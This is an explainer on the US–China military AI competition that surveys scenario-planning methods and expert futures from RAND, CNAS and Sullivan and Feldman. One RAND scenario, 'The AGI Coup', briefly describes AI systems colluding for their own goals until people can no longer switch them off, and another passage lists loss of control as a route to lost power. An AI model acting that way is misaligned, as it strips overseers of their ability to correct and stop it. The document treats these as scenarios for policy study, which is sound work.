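# Scenarios for the US–China military AI competition: methods, futures and signposts

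## The US–China military AI competition and the purpose of foresight

The United States and China are both putting artificial intelligence (AI) into their armed forces, and each treats the other as its main competitor in doing so. The outcome could affect which side would win a war over Taiwan, how fast such a war would escalate, and whether each country's nuclear weapons would still deter an attack. Nobody can predict that outcome with much confidence, so some analysts practise foresight, the systematic study of several possible futures in order to prepare for them.

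### What armed forces use AI for

AI is not itself a weapon. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that drafted the first US policy on autonomous weapons, compared it in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) to electricity and the internal combustion engine, which changed armies by changing nearly everything they use.

In intelligence work, software searches more data than people can read. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* gives the example of Task Force Ocean, a US Office of Naval Research project to collect ocean data and train software to beat people at tracking tasks. For targeting, American officers have the Maven Smart System, which marks possible targets in imagery and other sensor data. For command, the Joint Fires Network shares targeting information between services. MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology, lists both among the systems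 the Pentagon wants to fund as parts of one command network for all the services. Decision-support software goes further and recommends what to do. The Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's new name for the Defense Department, has a project called Agent Network to develop AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The agents are meant for everything from planning a campaign to the "kill chain", the steps between finding a target and striking it.

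Countries have had automated missile defenses since at least the 1980s, before the current wave of AI. Once the crew of a US Navy warship switches on the automatic mode, the system detects incoming missiles and fires at them without waiting for a person. But Scharre told Luisa Rodriguez in an October 2025 interview that people still steered most of the drones in Ukraine by remote control, and that the drones did not work together. He expects cooperating swarms over the next several decades.

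Scharre expects AI adoption to be fastest in cyber operations, because software there needs no vehicle, fuel or factory. The US National Security Agency (NSA) already uses Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, to find and patch weaknesses in the Pentagon's own systems, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026). Officials were also testing whether Mythos could break into well-protected foreign networks. Logistics gets less attention, but the Pentagon also plans to use AI there to help maintain equipment.

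### What each government says it wants

On 9 January 2026 the US Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to become an "AI-first" fighting force and to extend its "Military AI Dominance". His memo is mostly about speed. Hegseth wants the military to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and wants a board that meets monthly and can waive any internal rule not required by law. He also told the department to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not reliably do what its makers intend.

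President Xi Jinping wants the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, to be "basically modernized" by 2035 and "world-class" by the middle of the century, according to *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* (Qi, 2026), by Qi Haotian, who teaches international studies at Peking University. The Pentagon puts the second date at 2049, in a preface reprinted by Small Wars Journal. The PLA is also under orders to be ready by 2027. The Pentagon ties this goal to the ability to fight over Taiwan, but Xi has not announced a date for war. Erickson (2026), in *Latest Pentagon Report*, notes that American analysts saw continued progress toward the 2027 goal despite extensive purges of the PLA's leadership.

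In these plans, the term for adopting AI is "intelligentization". The PLA uses "intelligentized warfare" to mean war in which AI is built into weapons, command and information systems. *U.S.-China Competition and Military AI* (2023), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the Washington think tank where Scharre works, describes the purpose as gaining an edge over the United States and calls success uncertain. Nishanth P writes in *China's new five-year plan reinforces PLA shift to 'intelligentised' warfare* that the plan for 2026–30 reinforces the shift to this kind of warfare. But the plan also repeats policies that are years old, which the Jamestown Foundation's *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power* takes as a sign that earlier reforms had limited effect.

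### Models, chips and weights

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks, but definitions differ. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, for example, reserves the term for AI that can follow broad instructions and design its own algorithms for new problems. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. It helps to check which kind of AI an author means, because a scenario that assumes superintelligence describes a very different war from one that assumes better image recognition.

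Developers train these models by running vast numbers of calculations on specialized chips. This computing power, or "compute", is the input governments can restrict most easily. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, which produces Rodriguez's podcast, Scharre argued that algorithms give no lasting advantage because they spread quickly, that data probably favors neither country, and that the United States has a "massive" advantage in compute. That advantage comes partly from the chip designer Nvidia and partly from American technology in the machines and software that chipmakers need. But the factories that make the most advanced chips are in Taiwan, about a hundred miles from the Chinese coast.

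A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. When a developer publishes them, as the Chinese company DeepSeek does, the model is "open-weight". Anyone with suitable hardware, including foreign armies, can then run a copy, and the developer cannot recall the copies. As good open-weight models become more common, a country gains less from having trained the best one.

### Nuclear forces and strategic stability

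Strategic stability is a condition in which no nuclear power sees a gain in striking first or in rushing to build more weapons. It depends on survivability. If a country expects enough of its nuclear weapons to survive a surprise attack, it can wait in a crisis, and its rival gains nothing by attacking. Nuclear powers therefore hide some of their weapons in submarines and move others around on trucks.

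AI might make it harder to hide submarines and missile trucks. Seabed sensors could detect submarines passing through narrow waters, and drones could follow the trucks while software combines the data almost in real time. Qi describes how the stronger side could then be tempted to destroy the other's forces before they can fire, while the weaker side, fearing this, could face a choice to "use it or lose it". The same pressure could arise even if the tracking does not work, because a government only has to stop trusting that its forces are hidden.

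False alarms are the other worry. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an American missile attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it to be a false alarm. An officer who trusted the system more might have passed the warning to his superiors. In November 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons.

It is unclear how large these dangers are. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* concedes that there is too little evidence to answer this empirically, and proposes that much depends on how safe a state already feels. On this view, a government that trusts its ability to retaliate has little reason to hand nuclear tasks to machines, while one that fears losing its weapons may take the risk.

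### Is it an arms race?

Scharre says the competition is not an arms race. He uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, which requires two or more states whose military spending grows abnormally fast at the same time because of their rivalry. In Wallace's data, spending normally grew 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, but in an arms race growth exceeds 10 percent and can reach 25. Scharre compared these rates with a Bloomberg Government estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal 2020, about 0.7 percent of its budget. In 2025 he put the share at about 1 percent, which he said was "not even a priority."

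He instead sees a competition in adoption. If American laboratories lead Chinese ones by six to twelve months but the US military is five or ten years behind the laboratories, that lead "means nothing", and the advantage goes to whichever military learns to use the technology better.

The opposing view has official backing. Hegseth's memo calls the competition a race several times and an "AI arms race" once. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) also requests $102.5 billion for AI and autonomous systems, about 7 percent of a planned $1.45 trillion. More than half of that request is for drones and defenses against them, but the AI items come to $48.9 billion, or 3.4 percent of the planned total. MeriTalk reported that total defense spending would rise by 44 percent in one year. Outside government, Charles Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the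 AI Arms Race*, expects AI to bring a "profound reordering" of what determines military power.

The 1 percent figure is therefore out of date as a guide to American intentions, but this does not show that Wallace's test is met. Much of the AI money would cover several years, and it depended on a special spending bill whose chances senators already doubted in June 2026 (Novelly, 2026, *'A terrible risk': Senate appropriators dim prospects of another defense reconciliation bill*). Most of the 44 percent would pay for other things. The test also involves two countries, so an American budget request cannot settle it.

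The label matters less than the delay between when a lab releases a model and when a military uses it, because Scharre's argument depends on that delay being long. If Hegseth gets the 30-day delay he wants, a six-month lead starts to matter. The NSA's work with Mythos suggests that the delay is already short in cyber operations. Elsewhere, institutions still slow adoption. In July 2026, amid a feud between Hegseth and Anthropic over limits on military use, the Air Force told contractors to remove the company's products from weapons software by 1 September. Within a month, the contractors learned that they could ignore the order for now.

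According to Qi, Beijing says it does not seek an AI arms race. But Qi doubts that either Beijing or Washington will hold back, because each sees the other's new deployments as pressure to match or exceed them. Scharre calls this a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to make itself safer make others less safe. Qi thinks the term is too mild, because both governments also want to shift the balance in their own favor.

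### Scenarios, forecasts, wargames and signposts

Writers on the future of this competition use four words that are easy to confuse. A crisis over Taiwan in which American and Chinese commanders both rely on AI decision aids can illustrate the differences.

A scenario is an internally consistent description of one possible future and how it comes about. For example, Chinese ships might begin to stop cargo bound for Taiwan, and the United States might respond by moving bombers closer. Each side's software then classifies the other's precautions as preparation for an attack, and commanders with minutes to decide follow its advice. Each step must follow plausibly from the one before, but the writer does not claim that any of it will happen.

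A forecast is a claim that a defined event will happen by a given date, usually with a probability attached, such as a 5 percent chance that China blockades Taiwan before 2030 (an invented figure). After that date, anyone can check whether the event happened, and over many forecasts they can judge the forecaster's accuracy.

In a wargame, players play the American and Chinese commanders, receive the software's advice and decide what to do. The organizers learn what these players chose, and often why, but not what real commanders would do. The choices can include moves that a scenario writer working alone might never have thought of.

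A signpost is an observable event or measurement that makes one scenario more likely relative to the others. A Chinese exercise in which staff officers act on the software's recommendation without waiting for a general could be a signpost for this crisis. A routine naval drill near Taiwan would be a poor one, since it would happen in almost any future.

### Why forecasting alone is not enough

Forecasters like to start from a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past. There has not yet been a war between two great powers whose commanders both relied on modern AI, so there are almost no similar events to count. Older wars and crises are informative only to the extent that AI doesn't change how such conflicts unfold, which is disputed.

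Secrecy hides much of the remaining evidence. The Pentagon's budget request includes $2.4 billion for "AI-Enabled Deterrence", but the details are classified. Analysts can count ships and aircraft, but they cannot easily tell whose swarming software is better. Scharre points out that the two militaries may not know either until they fight. Collecting more indicators does not always help. In the 1980s Soviet intelligence built a system called VRYAN to estimate the likelihood of a surprise American attack from signs such as blood bank stocks and the whereabouts of leaders. KGB officers, whose superiors judged them on how much they reported, filled it with worthless data.

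Both governments also react to each other and to predictions. A convincing forecast that China will lead in military AI by 2030 could frighten Congress into spending enough to prevent it, and the forecast would then fail because people believed it. Forecasting still works for narrow questions about the near future, such as whether a budget will pass by the end of the year, but it is much less useful for predicting who will hold the advantage in 2035.

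Researchers have tried several substitutes for the missing data. Some build scenario matrices, which cross two uncertain drivers (factors that shape the future, such as how fast AI capability spreads) to get four futures. Others survey experts, write storylines with dated events, or use formal models to work out what rational rivals would do. Some run wargames with human players or language models. All of these methods produce claims about what could happen, and researchers use signposts to compare those claims with events.

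## How scenario matrices are built

A scenario matrix combines two uncertain drivers. Each driver forms an axis between two opposite outcomes, and each of the four boxes describes a different future. According to *The current state of scenario development* (2007), there are more than two dozen ways to develop scenarios, but the matrix has become so standard that most practitioners do not know there are so many.

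### Origins at RAND and Shell

strategy+business, a management magazine, traces scenario planning to short stories that Herman Kahn, a young analyst at the US defense think tank RAND, began telling in the late 1940s about how hostile countries might use nuclear weapons. Gaston Berger, Bertrand de Jouvenel and others began similar work in France at about the same time. According to Harvard Business Review (2013), the Americans came to attach probabilities to their futures, while the French wrote more about what ought to happen. Ted Newland and Pierre Wack, planners at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell, knew both traditions but avoided both habits, and wanted above all for scenarios to be plausible.

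By 1972 Shell's analysts had found that demand for oil was far outstripping supply. Johansen recounts in *Scenario modelling with morphological analysis* that they concluded only ten years of low economic growth would bring the two back into balance. They therefore treated higher prices as certain and dropped the scenario in which oil stayed cheap. The next year Arab producers imposed an embargo and prices soared. Shell's success in anticipating the rise owed at least as much to the research that ruled out this scenario as to the imagination people usually credit.

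### From a question to four futures

*The Futures Toolkit* (2024), which the British Government Office for Science wrote for officials who have never done scenario work, starts with a question and an end date, usually ten to twenty years away and never less than five. A group that asks a narrow question can miss the most important change. For example, a group that asks about the future of the car may miss a shift in how people travel, and one that asks about Chinese drones may miss a change in who commands them.

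The group then lists drivers. Most groups use a checklist called PESTLE or PESTEL (political, economic, social, technological, environmental and legal) so that a group of engineers, for example, doesn't list only technologies. Drivers are easier to discuss when the group writes each one with a direction, such as "sustained economic growth in China" rather than "the economy".

Next, participants chart the drivers by how important they are and how certain their outcome is. Important drivers whose outcome is certain belong in every scenario. In a study of Taiwan, for example, the width of the strait is the same in all four futures. Important drivers whose outcome is uncertain, such as whether drones become able to fight in swarms, are "critical uncertainties", and the axes come from these.

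To choose the axes, the group restates each of at least ten critical uncertainties as a line between two opposite outcomes and sorts the lines into two categories, such as technological and social. Everyone then votes for the most significant line in each category. The worksheet in GO-Science's *Scenarios* (2024) allows 45 to 60 minutes for all of this. A workshop can have as few as eight people, so a short vote by a small group can decide which four futures a ministry studies.

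The two axes should be independent, meaning that knowing the outcome on one is little help in predicting the outcome on the other. Suppose the axes are the speed of AI progress and the size of military AI budgets. If fast progress nearly always brings big budgets, the box with fast progress and small budgets describes a very unlikely future, and the matrix has fewer than four plausible futures.

Participants then describe life in each box and check that the details fit together. For example, a story in which both countries verify a ban on autonomous weapons can't also include swarms that choose their own targets. The group suggests names for each future and votes on them, ideally choosing names that don't reveal which future it prefers. After the workshop, someone writes up each future as a narrative.

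The last step is to test policies. Officials draw a table with their policy options down the side and the four scenarios across the top. For each cell, they imagine that the scenario has come true and judge whether the policy is robust, redundant or in need of changes. They can adopt a policy that works in all four scenarios and keep one that works in only some as a contingency plan. GO-Science calls a single workshop like this "rough and ready" and expects complex policies to need several rounds.

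### One study in full: US–China defense competition to 2050

Alexis José Colmenares-Zapata, who teaches international relations at a postgraduate institute in Quito, Ecuador, used a matrix to advise small countries caught between the two powers. Colmenares-Zapata (2025), in *AI amid the US-China Rivalry*, began with a review of publications and government documents, and sorted the results into a PESTEL table of 16 variables:

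| Dimension | Variables |
| --- | --- |
| Political | geopolitical competition; government policies; international alliances |
| Economic | investment in AI; industrial competitiveness; global economic power |
| Social | ethical challenges; privacy; human rights; unequal access to technology |
| Technological | advances in AI; autonomous systems; changes in war |
| Environmental | indirect environmental impact of military technology |
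| Legal | regulation of autonomous weapons; enforcement of ethical rules |

Experts then ranked the variables with the Régnier Abacus, a French voting method in which each expert picks a color, rather than a number, to show how important a variable is. The answers form a grid with a row for each variable and a column for each expert, so a row in one color shows agreement and a row of mixed colors shows disagreement. *Foresight surveys*, from the French foresight center Futuribles, contrasts this with the Delphi method, in which experts answer several rounds of questions and the organizers try to bring them to a shared view.

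Two drivers became the axes, "Cybersecurity and Digital Manipulation" and "Militarization and Space Race". They give these four futures:

| | Militarization and space race slow down | Militarization and space race speed up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **High-tech data manipulation** | Masters of Cyberspace, Peace in the Stars | Digital Supremacy and the Conquest of Space |
| **Low-tech data manipulation** | Echoes of Demilitarization and Digital Protection | Land Battles and Technology on Hold |

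In "Masters of Cyberspace", cyberwar has almost replaced fighting. Both governments use AI to sway public debate in the other country, but they keep weapons out of space and develop exploration technology together. In "Digital Supremacy", there are armed satellites and bases on the Moon and Mars, and AI helps move forces and respond to threats in real time. In "Echoes of Demilitarization", ethical worries and high costs have slowed AI, both powers disarm, and international standards govern how people use data. In "Land Battles", space is heavily armed and digital technology has stagnated, which leaves most countries open to attack.

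The table of 16 variables doesn't mention space or cybersecurity, the matrix's two axes, and Colmenares-Zapata doesn't explain how they came to outrank the variables listed. The article doesn't include the ranking scores or the mosaic, so readers can't tell whether the experts agreed, and it doesn't give the number of experts. Colmenares-Zapata chose them for their research experience, reputation and part in public debates. The conclusion describes the surveys as Delphi, which is a different method.

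The axes are probably not independent. Cyberattacks and military build-ups both tend to increase when two governments are hostile, so "Digital Supremacy" and "Echoes of Demilitarization" are more plausible than the other two scenarios. Mixed cases are possible, as when American and Soviet crews docked in orbit in 1975, during the Cold War. But both countries kept their arsenals, whereas "Masters of Cyberspace" needs two governments that attack each other online and have nearly stopped arming everywhere else.

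Each axis also combines several variables. A naval build-up around Taiwan with no weapons in space has no obvious place in the grid. The low end of the digital axis means strong protection in "Echoes of Demilitarization" and weak protection in "Land Battles".

The bigger problem for a study of military AI is that the axes leave out which country has better AI, whose forces adopt it faster, and how much control people keep over weapons, so none of the four futures specifies these things. Autonomous weapons are in the PESTEL table but play no part in the choice of axes. The matrix is mostly about cyber operations and space, and AI is secondary. Readers can't use it to judge, for instance, Paul Scharre's argument that the military that learns to use AI better will have the advantage.

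Colmenares-Zapata lists implications for small states under each scenario and makes recommendations including better cybersecurity, AI regulation and space diplomacy. The article doesn't include the final test of each policy against each future, which might have shown how well each recommendation works in different futures. For example, a small country that relies on one superpower's satellites would do well in the two futures where space is peaceful but would need a backup in the others.

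### More than two drivers

The obvious remedy for a matrix that leaves things out is to add drivers, but the number of futures then grows quickly. Three yes-or-no questions give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 worlds, which is still few enough to describe one by one. Jake Sullivan, a former US national security adviser, and Tal Feldman chose this design for their scenarios of the AI competition. Five drivers with three possible states each give 3⁵ = 243 combinations. An invented set for the US–China competition could look like this:

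| Driver | Three possible states in 2040 |
| --- | --- |
| Pace of AI progress | stalled; steady; much faster |
| Gap between the best models each military can use | under six months; six months to two years; over two years |
| Access to the best models | secret; for sale; weights published at release |
| Delay before militaries use new models | months; a few years; a decade |
| Limits on military AI | none; informal; verified treaty |

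Five drivers with three states each produce 243 scenarios, which is too many to read, and many of them make no sense. Morphological analysis, a method developed by the Swiss-American astronomer Fritz Zwicky, removes the impossible ones without examining each scenario. Analysts take two drivers at a time and judge which of their states can exist together. Five drivers make 10 pairs, and each pair has 3 × 3 = 9 combinations of states, so analysts make only 90 judgments.

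Each impossible pair removes many combinations at once. If developers publish the weights of the best models at release, neither military can be two years behind in the models it can use, at least if both have the chips to run them. The other three drivers can still take any of their three values, so excluding this pair removes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations. The analysts might also decide that a gap of over two years would not survive a long stall in AI progress, because the side behind would catch up. That would also rule out 27 combinations, but 9 of them are already gone, so 198 of the original 243 would remain.

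The first judgment is nearly a matter of logic, while the second is a guess about the world. *General Morphological Analysis* (Ritchey 2022) allows both, and also lets analysts exclude combinations because they are undesirable, if they clearly label those exclusions. Ritchey reports that the checks typically remove 90 or even 99 percent of the combinations. Checking pairs instead of whole combinations saves more work as the problem grows. A sixth driver with three states would triple the combinations to 729 but raise the number of pairs only from 90 to 135.

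Norwegian defense planners used the method for a major study in 2007. They described threats to Norway by actor, goal, method and means, which gave 768 combinations. After 176 pairwise checks, 12 remained, and the planners grouped these into six classes, from strategic attack to crime. Their single judgment that no state could take control of all of Norway eliminated every scenario of total conquest or regime change. They reasoned that Russia was the only candidate and lacked the forces to do it before Norway and NATO could respond. Johansen recommends repeating the analysis with different judgments to see how much the result changes.

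Johansen also thinks scenarios built from drivers explain wars poorly, because wars often start through accidents, misperceptions and sudden political changes. One fix is to imagine the war has already happened and work backward to what must have caused it. Morphological analysis avoids the problem by leaving causes out. It identifies which futures are consistent, but analysts still have to work out how any of them could happen.

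### What scenarios do to probabilities

The main objection to scenario work is that imagining a future in detail makes it seem more likely. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years collecting predictions from experts on politics and economics. According to Collins's summary of Tetlock's 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*, the experts typically rated how likely each of three outcomes was, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position. When Tetlock ran experiments in which experts worked through scenarios before giving probabilities, their probabilities for mutually exclusive futures added up to more than one, the maximum possible total. CXO Advisory, an investment research site, notes in its summary of the book that open-minded experts were especially prone to this error, though they otherwise made the best forecasts.

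In a hypothetical example, an analyst estimates a 20 percent chance of war over Taiwan by 2035 and an 80 percent chance of no war. She then writes three stories of how war could start, through a blockade that escalates, a collision at sea or a planned invasion. Each sounds convincing, so she gives them 15, 10 and 15 percent. Her estimates now total 40 percent for war and still 80 percent for no war. If she scaled them down to add up to 100, war would be at 33 percent, well above her first estimate, although she has learned nothing new about China or Taiwan.

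Later research found the same kind of error among intelligence analysts. In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, analysts' probabilities changed when an outcome was split into parts. Training in a standard technique for comparing hypotheses did not make them more accurate. The researchers cut the average error by 61 percent when they afterward adjusted each analyst's estimates to follow the rules of probability and then combined the estimates across analysts.

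Training may also help. In a later forecasting project, some participants learned probabilistic reasoning and others learned to develop scenarios, in sessions of less than an hour a year. In *Better forecasting*, Collins calls the program a rare case in which training people to overcome their biases worked. Unlike an ordinary matrix workshop, the scenario lessons taught people that the probabilities of all the options must add up to 100 percent, and so to avoid the error that Tetlock had found.

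### Preparing without predicting

Defenders reply that they never meant scenarios as forecasts. Wack argued that the future had become "a moving target" and that companies should stop looking for better forecasters. A manager or general who has thought through four futures should recognize a change sooner and have a response ready. On this view, inflated probabilities do little harm because nobody needs them.

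Planners can choose a policy without estimating how likely each scenario is if they can afford one that works in all of them. For example, an army that may lose its satellites in two of four scenarios can buy backup radios without deciding how likely those two are. But when the options are expensive and succeed in different scenarios, the choice depends on which scenario is more likely.

A planner who compares military plans by counting the scenarios in which each succeeds has in effect assumed that all the scenarios are equally likely. *Strategic Positioning in Tactical Scenario Planning* (Whitacre, Abbass and colleagues, 2009) scores a plan by adding up the probabilities of the scenarios in which it succeeds. Suppose the Pentagon can afford only one of two plans. New bombers would succeed in scenarios 1, 3 and 4, and a drone force in scenarios 1 and 2. If all four scenarios are equally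 likely, the bombers score 75 percent and the drones 50. If scenario 2 has a probability of 60 percent, scenario 1 has 20 and the others have 10 each, the bombers score 40 percent and the drones 80.

Whitacre and colleagues think such probabilities are meaningful for short-term planning, but expect long-term plans to run into surprises that no one can predict from past trends. The most expensive military choices are long-term. A plan that passes the test in all four boxes can also fail in a future outside the matrix.

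Whether scenario work leads to better decisions is still mostly unknown. The studies of analysts and forecasters measured the accuracy of probabilities, not the quality of decisions. Shell's experience in the 1970s is a single case, with no otherwise similar company that skipped scenarios to compare it with. GO-Science recommends the method but warns officials that it will be hard to prove afterward that a good decision came from it. A fairer test would give several planning teams the same problem, let only some of them use scenarios, and have outsiders judge the plans without knowing which teams had used them.

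## The futures described by expert scenarios

Four sets of scenarios from the United States and Europe show which futures experts take seriously. RAND published eight scenarios in July 2025, and Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman described eight "worlds" in Foreign Affairs in January 2026. CNAS and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, produced the other two sets. Most of these futures involve AI far more capable than the targeting and planning software that armed forces use now, so they are a better guide to how AGI might shift the balance of power than to how a war would go with today's weapons.

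### Eight futures after AGI

In the RAND report *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) chose futures for their impact rather than their likelihood. They call the effects they study "perhaps unlikely but significant", and reason that even a small chance of catastrophe can justify preparing for it. They define AGI as AI that can perform any intellectual task people can, and assume it is possible and will transform the world.

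The team interviewed 26 AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, including former policymakers, about five draft futures, then revised the drafts. The interviewees never saw the final eight scenarios, and only "The Corked Bottle" kept its name from the drafts. Interviewers asked which draft was most likely, but the published summary lists common themes and doesn't report how many interviewees chose each draft. Most interviewees were experts on AI, and Pavel and colleagues acknowledge that this may have tilted the scenarios toward technical questions. Only two of the eight scenarios are mainly about a military confrontation, and neither describes how a war would be fought.

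The interviewees often said that the outcome would depend on how centralized AGI development is, so this became one axis of the matrix. The other axis is who gains power:

| | United States gains | US adversaries gain | Both lose power | AGI development halts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Several actors develop AGI** | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
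| **One actor leads** | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

In "Cold War 2", the two countries build roughly equal AGI, and the United States loses its clear military edge. Autonomous aircraft, ships and submarines add to the tension over Taiwan and the South China Sea, where either side could misread an encounter. The scenario assumes that AGI stays so expensive that only large companies and states can build it.

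In "Mushroom Cloud Computing", China believes American AI and chip controls are pushing it into permanent decline and takes radical action, perhaps by threatening to seize Taiwan. Pavel and colleagues compare this to Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, though they note that China, unlike Japan then, has nuclear weapons and deep ties to the world economy that might restrain it. The scenario requires Chinese leaders to believe that AGI will be decisive, whether or not they are right. It assumes that a country can stop a rival's AI program by controlling key parts of the supply chain.

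"The New '90s" is named for the decade when the United States had no equal. In this scenario, AI is much better at finding security holes than at fixing them, so the US government takes direct control of its development. Other countries fall more than a year behind in building AGI and several years behind in using it, while American military advantages compound. The scenario assumes that the United States can do most of the development work without other countries and can prevent rivals from stealing the results.

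In "Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads", companies in the United States, Europe, China and Japan all build AGI, but the technology favors neither attack nor defense, so the military balance doesn't change suddenly. The United States and its allies pull ahead by adopting AGI faster and restricting China's access to chips. The scenario assumes that a technical lead brings a lasting advantage, which Pavel and colleagues call unclear because a country that copies quickly might get the same benefits.

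"The Corked Bottle" begins with an accident in which AI damages critical infrastructure. Frightened governments sign a treaty that lets inspectors monitor data centers, but the United States and China both cheat and keep exploring military uses. The scenario assumes that the accident comes early enough for a treaty to help, and that AGI is hard enough to build that only a few countries need to be restrained.

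"The Wild Frontier", by contrast, assumes that AGI is cheap and easy to build. Criminals, political radicals and many governments obtain it through stolen or published weights, and the United States and China exhaust their resources responding to them.

In "The AGI Coup", companies and armed forces hand important tasks to AI systems. The systems start to cooperate in pursuit of their own goals, until people can no longer switch them off. The scenario assumes that such systems can collude and that human oversight fails. Pavel and colleagues do not try to explain how the takeover would happen.

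In "Authoritarian Advantage", AGI gives Chinese leaders better surveillance and the honest advice that an autocrat's subordinates often withhold, while unemployment and disinformation weaken the United States. The scenario assumes that AGI suits authoritarian government better than democracy. It has almost no military content.

The column headings fit some scenarios only loosely. "Cold War 2" is listed as a gain for America's adversaries but ends in near parity. AGI development does not stop in "The Corked Bottle", since both countries continue in secret, and "Mushroom Cloud Computing" ends before anyone learns whether it stops. The matrix's second axis is also an outcome, where an ordinary matrix would use a driver. In effect, the team fixed the ending and looked for assumptions that would lead to it.

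The assumptions behind the scenarios are the more useful part. In a RAND planning method from 1993, planners list the assumptions behind a plan and watch for signs that one is failing. For example, if the cost of building the best models fell so far that small companies could afford it, "Cold War 2" would become less plausible and "The Wild Frontier" more so.

### The same policy in different worlds

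In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Sullivan and Feldman (2026) ask which policies would still make sense if a government turned out to be wrong about the future. They build eight possible worlds from three yes-or-no questions.

One question is whether AI will reach superintelligence, which in their account can also improve itself, or will be "bounded and jagged". Bounded and jagged AI may be superb at coding and mathematics but poor at judgment or physical tasks, and it stops improving for a long time. Another question is whether rivals can easily copy a breakthrough, for instance by stealing weights or by distillation (training a weaker model to imitate a stronger one). Copying is hard if it also takes chips, data and expertise that a rival cannot get. The last question is whether China is racing to build the best models or concentrating on using AI and copying American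 advances.

| World | AI progress | Copying | Is China racing? | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | superintelligence | hard | yes | a struggle to reach the frontier first |
| Two | superintelligence | hard | no | an American lead with no close rival |
| Three | superintelligence | easy | yes | rapid spread to many states and groups |
| Four | superintelligence | easy | no | a brief American lead |
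| Five | bounded | hard | yes | a long race to innovate |
| Six | bounded | hard | no | a comfortable American lead |
| Seven | bounded | easy | yes | a race to spread and use AI |
| Eight | bounded | easy | no | a contest over deployment, as with 5G networks |

China is racing in Worlds One, Five and Seven. World Five is World One without superintelligence, and World Seven is World Five with easy copying, so comparing the three shows how each change affects policy.

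Export controls matter most in World One. Sullivan and Feldman would tighten them there "to the limits of enforceability", at every layer of the chip supply chain, because even a narrow lead in superintelligence could be decisive. In World Five, controls are still useful for slowing China, but they must not stop American companies from selling AI systems abroad. In World Seven, China can reproduce American technology quickly, so controls achieve less and might hurt the United States in the competition to spread its systems. Washington might do better to let American companies publish safe versions of important models.

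The case for military adoption, by contrast, is stronger in Worlds Five and Seven than in World One. Sullivan and Feldman say little about adoption in World One because the priority there is to reach superintelligence first, possibly through a government program like the Manhattan Project. In World Five, they want "aggressive adoption" by both industry and the military. In World Seven, neither country can keep a breakthrough to itself for long. Sullivan and Feldman mostly discuss what this means for business and exports, but it should apply to armies too. If both sides have similar models, the one with better data and training will get more out of them. A small lead in models would be worth guarding closely in World One, but Scharre's warning that slow adoption can cancel out such a lead would apply in World Seven.

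Much of the disagreement over chip exports may therefore be about which of the eight worlds most resembles the real one. Someone who wants the tightest possible controls and someone who wants to sell more chips could agree on what to do in each world and still disagree about current policy.

Sullivan and Feldman advise officials to start with the world they think most likely, test each policy against it, and then hedge against the most dangerous worlds. They also ask which policies a government could reverse. It could end a ban on chip sales within weeks, but it could not recover chips already delivered or model weights already published. This favors keeping controls when in doubt. But controls can also have permanent effects. If they push China to build its own chip industry, that industry will remain after the controls are lifted.

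The worlds are also less separate than they appear in the table. Tighter export controls make copying harder, which moves World Seven closer to World Five. Sullivan and Feldman expect that if the United States reached superintelligence while China was not racing, China would start racing "overnight", turning World Two into World One. They wrote the framework for Washington, so it treats Chinese strategy as one of three unknowns and American strategy as the reader's choice. A planner in Beijing would need a matrix with American strategy as an unknown.

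### From AGI to military power

Building AGI would not by itself win a war. In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes argues that a country would have to use it for specific valuable tasks, and do them more cheaply than by other means. For example, an AGI might design a better anti-ship missile, but someone would still have to build it and train crews to fire it. If older missiles could sink the same ships for less money, the new design would add little. Stokes thinks turning AGI into power could sometimes "prove unworkable".

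He describes five routes by which AGI could change the balance between the two countries:

- faster economic growth and more productive capacity
- influence over the information that people around the world receive
- new military capabilities
- large-scale misalignment or loss of control
- political effects further downstream

Only the third is directly military, but economic growth also pays for ships and missiles. A country that loses control of its AI systems can lose power too, and could be worse off than one that never built them.

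*The Path of Most Resistance*, published by Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania's global policy center, similarly argues that AGI could bring strategic surprise only if it were integrated into military capabilities. It also argues that comparing AGI to a nuclear "wonder weapon" is misleading, because AGI is not a weapon and does its harm through information.

Stokes then divides the competition into four phases. In the first, both countries are pursuing AGI. In the second, one is on the cusp of it, in the third, only one has it, and in the fourth, both do. The second phase looks especially dangerous because the country that is behind may think it has one last chance to act. Some theorists have proposed basing deterrence on this, with each side ready to sabotage the other's AGI projects. Stokes recommends that American officials use a scenario exercise to work out when and how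 they could halt a Chinese AGI project. He wants the United States to be ready to copy or steal the technology if China develops AGI first. He also recommends diplomatic channels with China on AI, while accepting that rivalry and coordination will conflict.

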